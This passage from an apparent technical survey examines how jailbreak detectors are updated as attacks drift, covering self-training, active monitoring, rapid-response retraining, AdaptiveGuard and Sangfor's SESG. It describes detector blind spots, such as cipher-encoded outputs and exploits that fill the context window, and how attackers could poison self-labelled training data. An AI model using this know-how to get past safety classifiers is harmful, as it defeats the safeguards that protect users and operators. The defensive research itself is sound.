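where α_0 is the initial loss. If inputs move by half the margin each week, β is 4. Even an initial loss of 0.1% gives a limit above 100% after four weeks, so the bound has nothing to offer an operator who retrains weekly for nine months. A better proof couldn't remove the exponential growth without stronger assumptions, because Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss really does grow exponentially. But if the initial loss is zero and data are unlimited, it stays at zero.

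Under looser assumptions, Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound in which errors add up instead of multiplying:

ε_T ≤ ε_0 + O(T·Δ + T/√n) + smaller terms

Here ε_0 and ε_T are the initial and final losses, Δ is the average distance between successive distributions, n is the number of inputs per batch, and O hides constant factors. This bound is far better than exponential growth, but it doesn't show that self-training beats leaving the classifier unchanged. One of the paper's lemmas limits a frozen classifier's loss similarly, to ε_0 plus a constant times the distance between the first and last distributions, which is at most T·Δ. The new bound therefore limits how much harm self-training can do, but evidence that it helps has to come from experiments.

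Other methods may accumulate less error. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes one that prevents error from accumulating in two idealised settings, though neither is close to real prompt traffic.

### Does jailbreak data change gradually?

Forum jailbreaks seem to meet the condition that the classes be separable, since Piet and colleagues' detector caught 99.7% of them at a 0.1% false positive rate when it had human labels throughout. The condition on class shares is more doubtful because real attacks can come in waves, whereas the benchmark simulates a constant ten jailbreaks a day.

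The condition on small movements is the hardest to meet. A new jailbreak template usually appears as a complete text and then becomes more popular, so the mix of prompts changes gradually but the individual prompts do not. Kumar and colleagues tested both kinds of change with a classifier of handwritten digits. When the images rotated gradually, up to 60 degrees, self-training raised accuracy on the final images from 31.9% to 87.9%. When they instead added a growing share of images already rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, accuracy reached only 33.5%. Self-training directly on the final images, without the intermediate ones, gave 33.0%.

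The jailbreak benchmark looks more like the mixing experiment, especially because the simulation introduces each exploit suddenly, on its most popular day. If self-training works on the benchmark anyway, that is probably because the new templates resembled the old ones. The frozen detector caught 95.8% of later jailbreaks, so most self-labels would have been right even without updates.

Repetition probably helps too, since the same template returns with many different payloads. If last week's detector catches 70% of the prompts that use a new template, most of those prompts are labelled as jailbreaks, and the next detector may learn to flag the template's wording and start catching the other 30%. If last week's detector catches only 30%, most of the labels are benign, and the next detector can learn that the template is benign. Real training is less predictable than this, but self-training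 is much more likely to help with a new style that the detector already partly recognises than with one it doesn't recognise at all.

### The continuous detector

Piet and colleagues used the same 3-billion-parameter model for self-training as for their frozen detector. They trained it on one month of human-labelled prompts, then retrained it every week on all the data collected so far.

| Updates after the first month | True positive rate at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
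|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% ± 2.00 | 95.8% ± 2.00 |
| Weekly, with self-labels | 99.8% ± 0.04 | 99.7% ± 0.06 |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% ± 0.03 | 99.7% ± 0.03 |

At the stricter threshold, the self-trained detector missed about 10 jailbreaks, compared with about 150 for the frozen one. Using human labels for every later prompt did not measurably improve the results. Piet and colleagues explain that the drift was slow enough that the detector's own labels were almost identical to the real ones. In the last month of data, the self-trained detector still caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, and it did equally well when they retrained it monthly.

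This is strong evidence that self-training can work on slowly changing forum jailbreaks. Self-training would be harder on live traffic, partly because jailbreaks are much rarer there. Jailbreaks make up about 17% of the benchmark, so at a false positive rate of 0.1% only about one in 200 jailbreak labels would be wrong. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, about half of those labels would be wrong at the same false positive rate. The operator could keep only the most confident jailbreak labels, but prompts in a new style tend to get lower scores, so this would discard many of the examples most useful for retraining.

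The training set also grows every week. Piet and colleagues warn that the cost of retraining on all of it could become a problem over several years.

### Where self-training breaks down

The results were much worse when the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month. The table shows its true positive rates with different retraining intervals.

| Updates after the first week | Self-labels, at 1% false positives | Self-labels, at 0.3% | Human labels, at 1% | Human labels, at 0.3% |
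|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Monthly | 96.7% | 95.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Every two months | 96.3% | 95.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

Without updates, the detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1% and 95.5% at 0.3%. Weekly self-training lowered detection by half a point at the looser threshold and raised it by 1.8 points at the stricter one. This may be because self-training pushes scores apart. When the detector labels a borderline jailbreak benign, retraining would lower the scores of similar prompts, so that even the looser threshold misses them. Borderline jailbreaks that it labels correctly would score higher after retraining, enough to pass the stricter threshold.

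The gain at a false positive rate of 0.3% almost disappeared with monthly updates and disappeared completely with updates every two months. The self-trained detector couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, perhaps because it had learned to give some benign prompts the highest possible score. Retraining on human labels kept the detection rate at 99.6% or higher in every case, so the self-labels caused the weakness, not the prompts or the retraining schedule.

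Piet and colleagues ran each of these tests only once. Since repeated runs of their main frozen detector had an uncertainty of 2 points, the half-point loss could easily be chance. The steady decline with longer intervals is more convincing because it appears at both thresholds with self-labels but hardly at all with human labels.

Trying to reduce the amount of training also hurt detection. Piet and colleagues again started from a month of human labels, but retrained the detector each week on only the prompts it was least certain about. At a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate fell from 99.8% with all the data to 97.8% with the most uncertain half and 96.8% with the most uncertain tenth. Both reduced sets gave a lower rate than the frozen detector's 98.0%, although the difference for the half is tiny. Uncertain prompts are often worth sending to human reviewers, who can correct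 the detector where it is weakest. In self-training, however, their labels are the most likely to be wrong, and leaving out the confident prompts removes most of the correct labels that would outweigh those errors.

The type of model also mattered. These figures are also at a false positive rate of 1%, with a month of initial labels and weekly retraining.

| Detector | Frozen | Self-labels | Human labels |
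|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, all weights trained | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama, all weights trained | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Small classifier on an unmodified Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

The small classifier could learn the new jailbreaks, since it did best of all when trained on human labels. But it did worse when trained on its own labels than with no retraining. Kumar and colleagues' theory suggests one reason. A classifier's predictions already match the labels it produced, and their analysis shows that retraining may leave all those predictions unchanged without regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its data. Training all the weights of a language model may make it better able to learn a general pattern that corrects a few wrong labels.

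The small classifier works much like a probe, so an operator shouldn't assume that self-training will help a probe just because it helped a fully trained model. But the loss was only 0.8 points in a single run, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with the probes companies now use.

### Evidence from faster drift

Malware researchers have tried self-training on data that change more than the jailbreak benchmark. An early example was DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updated itself without human labels. Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues re-examined it in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*. According to *ADAPT*, DroidEvolver's performance collapsed through self-poisoning once the tests used realistic proportions of malware, and an improved version also deteriorated quickly when it had only its own labels. In a later comparison, *MORPH* (2024) found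 that self-updates lowered the improved version's F1 score by 2.65%.

*ADAPT* tries to prevent self-poisoning by choosing its labels more carefully. It accepts a label only if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold τ, and it keeps separate thresholds for malware and harmless files because malware drifts more. Each month it updates them by

τ_new = λ·μ + (1 − λ)·τ_old

where μ is the average confidence of the inputs assigned to that class, and λ controls how fast the threshold changes. If the malware threshold is 0.90, average confidence has dropped to 0.70 and λ is 0.5, the new threshold is 0.80. The classifier can then learn from malware that a fixed threshold would have excluded. *ADAPT* also trains on blends of pairs of examples, which makes confidence a better guide to whether a label is right.

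The table shows F1 scores for the model that did best with *ADAPT* on each dataset.

| Dataset | Test period | Frozen | *ADAPT* | Retrained with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, Drebin features | 18 months | 0.449 | 0.571 | 0.683 |
| Android, APIGraph features | 66 months | 0.570 | 0.768 | 0.890 |
| Windows, EMBER | 11 months | 0.923 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| Windows, BODMAS | 6 months | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
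| PDF | 6 weeks | 0.980 | 0.991 | 0.988 |

On datasets where the frozen classifier lost little performance, including the jailbreak benchmark, self-training matched or slightly beat retraining on true labels. On the two Android datasets, it recovered only about half to three-fifths of the gap between the frozen classifier and one retrained on true labels. The slight wins over true labels probably come from *ADAPT*'s other training techniques, which the true-label retraining did not use.

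Less careful methods sometimes failed badly. In the same study, a self-training adaptive random forest ended up flagging 92% of harmless files on EMBER and missing 80% of malware in the PDF data. *LFreeDA* (2025) avoids repeated self-training because errors can spread quickly under severe drift. It still generates labels automatically, but it uses the unlabelled new data to train the labelling model.

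A jailbreak detector's mistakes on a new threat can fall mostly in one direction. Ming and colleagues report that the version of Sangfor's detector in use at the end of March 2026 caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling and flagged 67% of benign role-play prompts. Self-training would have labelled most of the harmful gambling requests benign and most of the benign role-play as jailbreaks, so each retraining would probably have reinforced the errors. Sangfor doesn't label its training data this way, and it selected these threats because its detector handled them badly. A self-training system would not detect such errors, since its own labels would look consistent.

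### Deliberate poisoning

These failures can all happen by accident, but self-training also lets attackers influence the next detector. Each jailbreak that the current detector misses becomes a training example labeled benign. Attackers who copy whatever works would supply many such examples without meaning to. Someone who understood the process might supply them on purpose, or try to make the detector block innocent users.

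Piet and colleagues don't test self-training against attackers who try to steer the labels, because they assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. Their 99.7% result therefore shows only that self-training can follow drift that isn't a response to the detector. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of a self-trained jailbreak detector against attackers who try to steer its labels.

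The closest work, *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), studies a regularly updated jailbreak classifier. That classifier learns from jailbreaks identified by people or other models, as in the method of Peng and colleagues, rather than from its own labels. Corrupting 1% of its training data made it miss up to 96% of some harmful prompts, or flag up to 100% of some benign ones. This result doesn't measure how easily someone could manipulate self-labels, but it shows that a small share of bad data can do serious damage. There may be fewer chances to catch such data when a detector retrains on its own labels with no outside check.

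Human review is the most obvious safeguard, but reviewing every label would defeat the purpose of self-training. Ming and colleagues instead require a person to confirm each new threat before their system generates training data and retrains the detector. They keep this step to make the process harder to poison, and it takes most of the roughly two hours of human work per threat. They don't report any attempt to poison the system, so it is unclear how well the step protects it.

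## Finding abrupt new styles and retraining on confirmed examples

Self-training works while the detector still recognises most new jailbreaks. If the detector misses most examples of a new style, someone has to find examples by other means, confirm them and retrain the detector on them. Finding them is often the hardest step, because people normally learn of jailbreaks from the detector.

### Detecting a jailbreak by its effect

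Piet and colleagues built a second system for this purpose, which they call active monitoring. It tests what a prompt does and ignores its style. A universal jailbreak should make a model answer many different harmful requests, even if its text resembles nothing in the detector's training data. The monitor needs no training of its own and follows three steps:

1. Keep only the prompts that drew a harmful response, according to OpenAI's moderation service.
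2. Ask a language model, GPT-4o mini, to separate the exploit from the payload and put a placeholder where the payload was.
3. Insert ten known harmful requests into the placeholder in turn, send the results to the small model Mistral 7B, and count the different kinds of harm in its responses.

Each of the ten requests asks for a different kind of harm, and Mistral normally refuses them all. If the responses contain at least five of these kinds of harm, the monitor labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

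Counting kinds of harm helps exclude prompts that have no reusable exploit. For example, if a prompt is a long, violent role-play, Mistral may ignore the inserted requests and continue the story all ten times. This gives ten harmful responses but only one kind of harm, so the role-play scores 1, while a strong universal jailbreak can score 10.

On the JailbreaksOverTime data, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful response, at a 1% false positive rate. It caught 81.5% of all attempts, including those that failed. The self-trained detector did better on the same data, at 99.8%, but much worse on attacks from AutoDAN and GCG, two automated methods that the dataset doesn't include. The table shows the share of effective jailbreaks that each system caught.

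| Attack method | Prompts | Drew a harmful response | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by self-trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 77% | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 1,200 | 74% | 79% | 14% |

These prompts combine only 32 AutoDAN exploits and 24 GCG exploits with 50 payloads each, so other exploits could give quite different rates. The gap between the two systems is still large. Most of the monitor's misses came from the second step, because GPT-4o mini had trouble separating the exploit from the payload when part of the prompt was nonsense.

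### Costs and blind spots of active monitoring

The first step reduces the compute needed, but the third still takes a lot. About 1,200 of roughly 19,700 WildChat prompts drew a response that the moderation service flagged. At the same rate, about 61,000 of the example service's 1,000,000 daily prompts would pass the first step, and testing them would take about 610,000 extra responses from the small model. A production model that refuses more often than Mistral would send fewer prompts to the monitor.

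False alarms are a bigger problem, since they would outnumber the jailbreaks caught by at least ten to one at a false positive rate of 1%. Some come from plainly harmful requests that Mistral answers without a jailbreak, and others from benign prompts with words such as "wound" or "abuse". Piet and colleagues therefore see the monitor as a way to show analysts possible new threats, and doubt that it should retrain a detector automatically. Analysts could save time by grouping alarms with similar exploits, since attackers reuse universal jailbreaks.

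Adding the monitor to the self-trained detector raised the true positive rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. Of the jailbreaks that the detector had missed, 57% produced a harmful response, and the monitor caught 75% of those. But a miss rate of 0.2% on about 3,500 jailbreaks is about seven prompts. The percentages are consistent with four of the seven producing a harmful response and the monitor catching three of those four. That is too few cases to estimate how much the monitor helps.

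The monitor can also miss whole types of attack. Single-purpose jailbreaks don't work with the ten test requests, and a jailbreak that works only on the protected model may fail on Mistral. Some exploits nearly filled Mistral's context window, leaving little room for a response. If an attacker has the model answer in a cipher, the moderation service may detect nothing harmful and drop the prompt at the first step. Piet and colleagues found no decline in the monitor's performance over ten months, but the moderation service is itself a classifier and could also become outdated.

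### Retraining from one example

A detector trained on a single confirmed jailbreak might learn little about the style behind it. In 2024 Peng and colleagues proposed a remedy called rapid response. A language model summarises the example's strategy and writes similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. The researchers generated up to 1,000 variants for each of six strategies, then fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard 2 on the variants and ordinary WildChat prompts. They set the threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

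Training on one example of each strategy reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. It reduced the success rate of variants held out of training, such as a different cipher, by 93.6%. The held-out variants kept 6.4% of their undefended success rate, about 16 times the 0.4% kept by the other attacks.

Most of the benefit came from the generated variants. When the researchers fine-tuned on repeated copies of the confirmed examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over familiar and held-out variants. With the full set of generated variants, the rate was about 1.3%. Filters that search for fixed text patterns also did well on familiar attacks after one example, but their effectiveness dropped much more on the held-out variants.

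Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can identify a successful jailbreak after the model has responded. They acknowledge that this may be too late if one harmful answer can cause serious damage. Rapid response is more useful when misuse takes many exchanges, or when attackers try a jailbreak on minor requests first.

Huang and colleagues report that Anthropic uses this approach in the safeguards for its more capable models and that OpenAI has proposed similar methods. They also found that a corrupted submission can still be a working jailbreak, so confirming that an example works doesn't show that it's safe to train on.

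### AdaptiveGuard: updating when a prompt looks unfamiliar

AdaptiveGuard, which Yang and colleagues developed with the toll-road company Transurban, tries to find new jailbreaks automatically. It is a small classifier with 137 million parameters, based on GPT-2. For each prompt it computes a vector f(x) from its own activations and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data:

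d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average vector for class c, and Σ describes how the vectors normally vary around their class averages. If the vector were a single number, this would be its distance from the average in standard deviations. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, AdaptiveGuard treats the prompt as out of distribution and updates itself. An ordinary harmful request should be close to the unsafe average and cause no update.

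In the main test, the trigger caught 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks from ten attack methods. About 97% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks, which implies it also flagged about 3.5% of the 954 ordinary prompts. But the task was fairly easy, because the ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters long, while many jailbreaks are much longer. AdaptiveGuard had also trained on over 17,000 jailbreaks from another collection to learn what unfamiliar prompts look like.

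Ming and colleagues later got weaker results for AdaptiveGuard when they compared it with their own system. The trigger never fired on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, and it flagged only 20% to 60% of examples of four other threats. AdaptiveGuard learns only from what its trigger flags, so it would never have adapted to the misinformation.

Yang and colleagues update AdaptiveGuard with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They gave it jailbreaks from one method at a time and tested it after every update on 50 others from the same method. It typically reached its best detection rate after two updates, including on template attacks, but some encoded or translated attacks took many more, up to 38.

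The updates contained only jailbreaks, so a detector could reach 100% in this test by learning to flag everything. Yang and colleagues checked for this by scoring each updated detector on 314 safe and 640 unsafe ordinary prompts. With LoRA, the F1 score was about 0.85 and hardly changed during the updates. When they retrained all the weights instead, it was 0.80. A detector that flagged every prompt would also score 0.80 on this set, because its precision would be 640/954 and its recall 1. Full retraining may therefore have made the detector lose the ability to recognize safe prompts, which LoRA apparently preserved.

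It is harder to judge whether a detector forgets earlier attacks. In another test, a single detector learned all ten methods in sequence and caught 100% of held-out attacks from each. But the researchers scored each method just after the detector had learned it and didn't retest it at the end. They also didn't test harmless prompts in the new styles or updates caused by false alarms. On the example service, a trigger that flagged 3.5% of ordinary prompts would produce about 35,000 false alarms a day, so a person or an automated system would have to label the flagged prompts before the detector could safely learn from them.

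### Storing examples and generating attacks in advance

A detector can also learn a new style without changing its weights. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores known jailbreaks and compares each new prompt with the most similar ones. If a jailbreak gets past this check but a second check catches the model's response, the system adds the prompt to the store. Starting with an empty store, the system went from catching 3.3% of jailbreaks to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. It caught nearly all template attacks after a few examples, but did much worse on prompts refined by an attacking model, which vary more in wording.

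The store gains a jailbreak only when the response check catches one. In a test of the full system on jailbreaks that had drawn unsafe responses, the response check caught only 15.9% of those the prompt check had missed. At that rate, about five would succeed for each one stored, although jailbreaks that get past a full store may be unusually hard to catch. The system also makes several language model calls per prompt. Running both checks takes about ten seconds and costs about $0.009, or $9,000 a day on the example service. The system's false positive rate on 1,000 generated benign prompts was 1.6%.

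*DARWIN* (2026) trains a guardrail continuously on jailbreaks from a generator that keeps developing new ones, instead of waiting for real attacks. The guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks. This true positive rate doesn't measure false alarms, and static benchmarks can't show whether the generator's jailbreaks resemble those attackers will use next.

### How Sangfor finds new threats

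Ming and colleagues, some of whom work at Sangfor, give the most detailed account of repeated updates to a detector in production. Their system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), has updated Sangfor's 1.7-billion-parameter classifier since April 2026. Before that, the company's security team labelled data and retrained the classifier by hand, and could handle three or four new threats a month.

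An update starts when the security team confirms a new jailbreak technique or a new category of harm. The team looks for new techniques itself, through customer reports, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums, because the researchers consider them too varied for reliable automatic detection. The team then writes a description of the technique or category and collects at least 30 examples.

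New categories of harm come mainly from customer complaints, but SESG also searches live traffic for them. It converts each conversation x into an embedding φ(x) and calculates a novelty score from the k = 10 most similar training examples:

s(x) = (1/k) · Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

The sum runs over those ten examples x′. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. With three neighbours instead of ten, cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a score of 0.2. SESG sets its threshold so that 1% of the training examples would score above it when compared with the rest. It groups the conversations above the threshold by similarity and sends the security team only groups of at least 30.

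This method could find much rarer threats than the drift monitors can, because it depends on the number of similar prompts, not their share of traffic. A new style that accounts for 11% of jailbreaks on the example service would produce 110 prompts a day. If they all scored as novel and fell into one group, the group would reach 30 members in under seven hours. But even if traffic looked exactly like the training data, about 10,000 prompts a day would exceed the threshold, and harmless new topics would form groups too. A busy service might therefore need a higher threshold or a larger minimum group.

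### Generating and selecting the training data

After confirmation, SESG generates about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half benign. For a new jailbreak technique, a language model derives rewriting rules from the confirmed examples and applies them to requests from a pool of over 100,000 that the security team has already labelled. SESG also rewrites harmless requests, so that the new style appears in both classes and can't serve as a sign of harm.

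For a new category of harm, the harmful and benign examples cover the same topic but differ in intent. In the gambling data, for example, a harmful request might be for a betting strategy and a benign one for ways to discourage gambling. If the benign examples came from unrelated conversations, the classifier could learn to block every mention of gambling.

Language models check each example against the boundary the security team drew when it confirmed the threat. SESG then runs the deployed classifier eight times on every remaining example. An example counts as hard if the classifier is wrong in any run or its average confidence is 0.8 or less. SESG keeps all the hard examples and adds a sample of easy ones. In the class the classifier handles better, the number of easy examples added is 50% of the number of hard ones; in the other class, it is 25%.

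Suppose the classifier tends to miss gambling requests, and 1,500 harmful and 500 benign examples are hard for it. SESG would keep all 2,000, then add 375 easy harmful examples and 250 easy benign ones. Harmful examples would still outnumber benign ones, but by 2.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

On the gambling data, the chosen rates gave an F1 score of 0.99 with 2,740 examples, compared with 0.97 for all 4,000. Swapping the 50% and 25% rates gave 0.94, and training on only the hard examples gave 0.90. On role-play, the chosen rates and the full set both gave 0.98, while swapping the rates gave 0.97. The main benefit therefore seems to be needing less data, and the evidence that the choice of rates matters comes mostly from the gambling data.

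SESG trains a new classifier from the original base model each time, using the data kept from every round, and decides what to do next from its F1 scores:

| Result after training | Next step |
|---|---|
| Below 0.90 on the new threat | Generate new data |
| At least 0.95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 0.05 | Deploy |
| Anything else | Train further by reinforcement learning, then test again |

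The reinforcement learning stage penalises missed harm more than false alarms and gives extra weight to examples the classifier keeps getting wrong. It raised the score on classical Chinese from 0.93 to 0.97 and on role-play from 0.93 to 0.98. If a threat fails twice, SESG passes it to the security team.

### Results from v0 to v6

Ming and colleagues followed six updates, from the version deployed on 30 March 2026 (v0) to v6. The table gives F1 scores on the six threats, in the order SESG learned them, and the average score on six general safety benchmarks.

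| Version | Classical Chinese | False territorial claims | Dangerous safety advice | Gambling | Role-play | Mathematical notation | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| v1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| v2 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| v3 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
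| v4 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| v5 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| v6 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Each threat's score rose sharply when SESG trained on it, but training on one threat raised the scores for the others only a little. The first five updates raised the score on mathematical notation from 0.58 to 0.69, and the sixth, which targeted it, raised it to 0.97. Frequent retraining therefore doesn't remove the need to find each new style. Three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

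The test sets make the early versions look worse than they were in ordinary use, because they consist mainly of harmful prompts that the deployed classifier had missed and benign prompts that it had wrongly flagged. The scores measure how well SESG corrects such errors, not how often the classifier makes them in live traffic.

Comparisons with other companies' detectors have a different problem, because those detectors may have been designed for other policies. Google's ShieldGemma-2B scored 0.00 on false territorial claims, but its developers may never have meant it to block them. Sangfor's customers need to enforce a policy against such claims, while another operator might allow them.

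An update took 16 hours, or 24 with reinforcement learning, including about two hours of human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Over roughly two months, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that generate its examples are weak in such languages. SESG handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't yet learn multi-turn attacks.

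The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before the security team notices a threat or the release review afterwards. If a style circulates for three weeks before a customer complains, cutting the update from 90 hours to 16 shortens the total exposure from about 25 days to 22. In that case, finding new styles sooner would help more than retraining even faster.

### Forgetting over many updates

Sangfor's classifier lost very little performance on threats it had already learned over the six updates. The largest drop was about 0.014, on classical Chinese, and it later recovered most of that. On OpenAI's moderation test set, a general benchmark, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.74 when SESG added gambling, then recovered to 0.77.

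Keeping old examples in the training data probably explains much of this stability, but that data will keep growing. SESG kept 50% to 70% of the 4,000 examples it generated for each of the six threats. At 15 threats every two months, it would add roughly 200,000 examples a year, about as many as v0's training set contained.

The deployment rule also allows gradual forgetting. It compares each new classifier only with the previous version, so a score could fall by 0.04 in each of five updates, or 0.20 in total, without breaking the rule. This didn't happen in the six published rounds. Comparing each new classifier's score on every threat with the best earlier score on that threat would prevent it.

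### False alarms on harmless uses of a style

Retraining can also make a detector block harmless prompts in the new style. Sangfor's classifier already had this problem with role-play, but the role-play update cut its false positive rate on harmless role-play prompts from 67% to 1.7%. On gambling, the rate fell from 18% to 1.5%. These rates are still at least 15 times the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues aim for on ordinary traffic. However, many of the test prompts were included because they had caused false alarms, so the comparison is harsh.

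Other detectors still flag some harmless role-play as jailbreaks. *SelfGuard* (2026) tested four detectors, all designed for prompts that combine text and images, on 218 benign role-play examples. Their false positive rates ranged from 7% to 34%. The best of them, SelfGuard itself, also flagged 18% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words.

An operator could easily overlook this kind of error. Suppose one benign prompt in 10,000 uses classical Chinese, and an update makes the detector flag all of them. The overall false positive rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, but the detector would block everyone who used the style innocently. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) addresses the same problem by generating harmless conversations that resemble attacks, because real harmless conversations rarely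 do. SESG's paired examples serve this purpose in training, but an operator also needs a separate test set of harmless prompts in each new style.

### Do generated examples match later attacks?

Generated training examples are useful only if they resemble what attackers write next. To check this, Ming and colleagues reproduced three published attack methods that SESG hadn't trained on, one for each of its new jailbreak styles. They report F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.97 for v6, but these test sets contain no benign prompts, so false alarms can't lower the score. With a precision of 1, the true positive rate is

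TPR = F1 / (2 − F1)

which gives the miss rates below.

| Published attack method | Missed by v0 | Missed by v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 40% | 11% |
| Role-play | 30% | 6% |
| Formal logic | 44% | 14% |

The generated examples clearly helped with attacks from another source, but v6 still missed up to one in seven of them, far more than you would expect from its F1 scores. The match was closer for Sangfor's own traffic, where v5 missed 2.3% of role-play attacks, compared with 4.0% of the reproduced ones.

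Also, nobody changed these existing attacks in response to an update. Peng and colleagues imitated such changes with their held-out variants, but they designed the variants themselves, whereas real attackers would keep the ones that work. A better test would measure, for each version of a detector, how many attacks in the style it had just learned got past it in the following weeks. Sangfor has the dated traffic to do this, but someone would have to search for the missed attacks with a method that doesn't depend on the detector.
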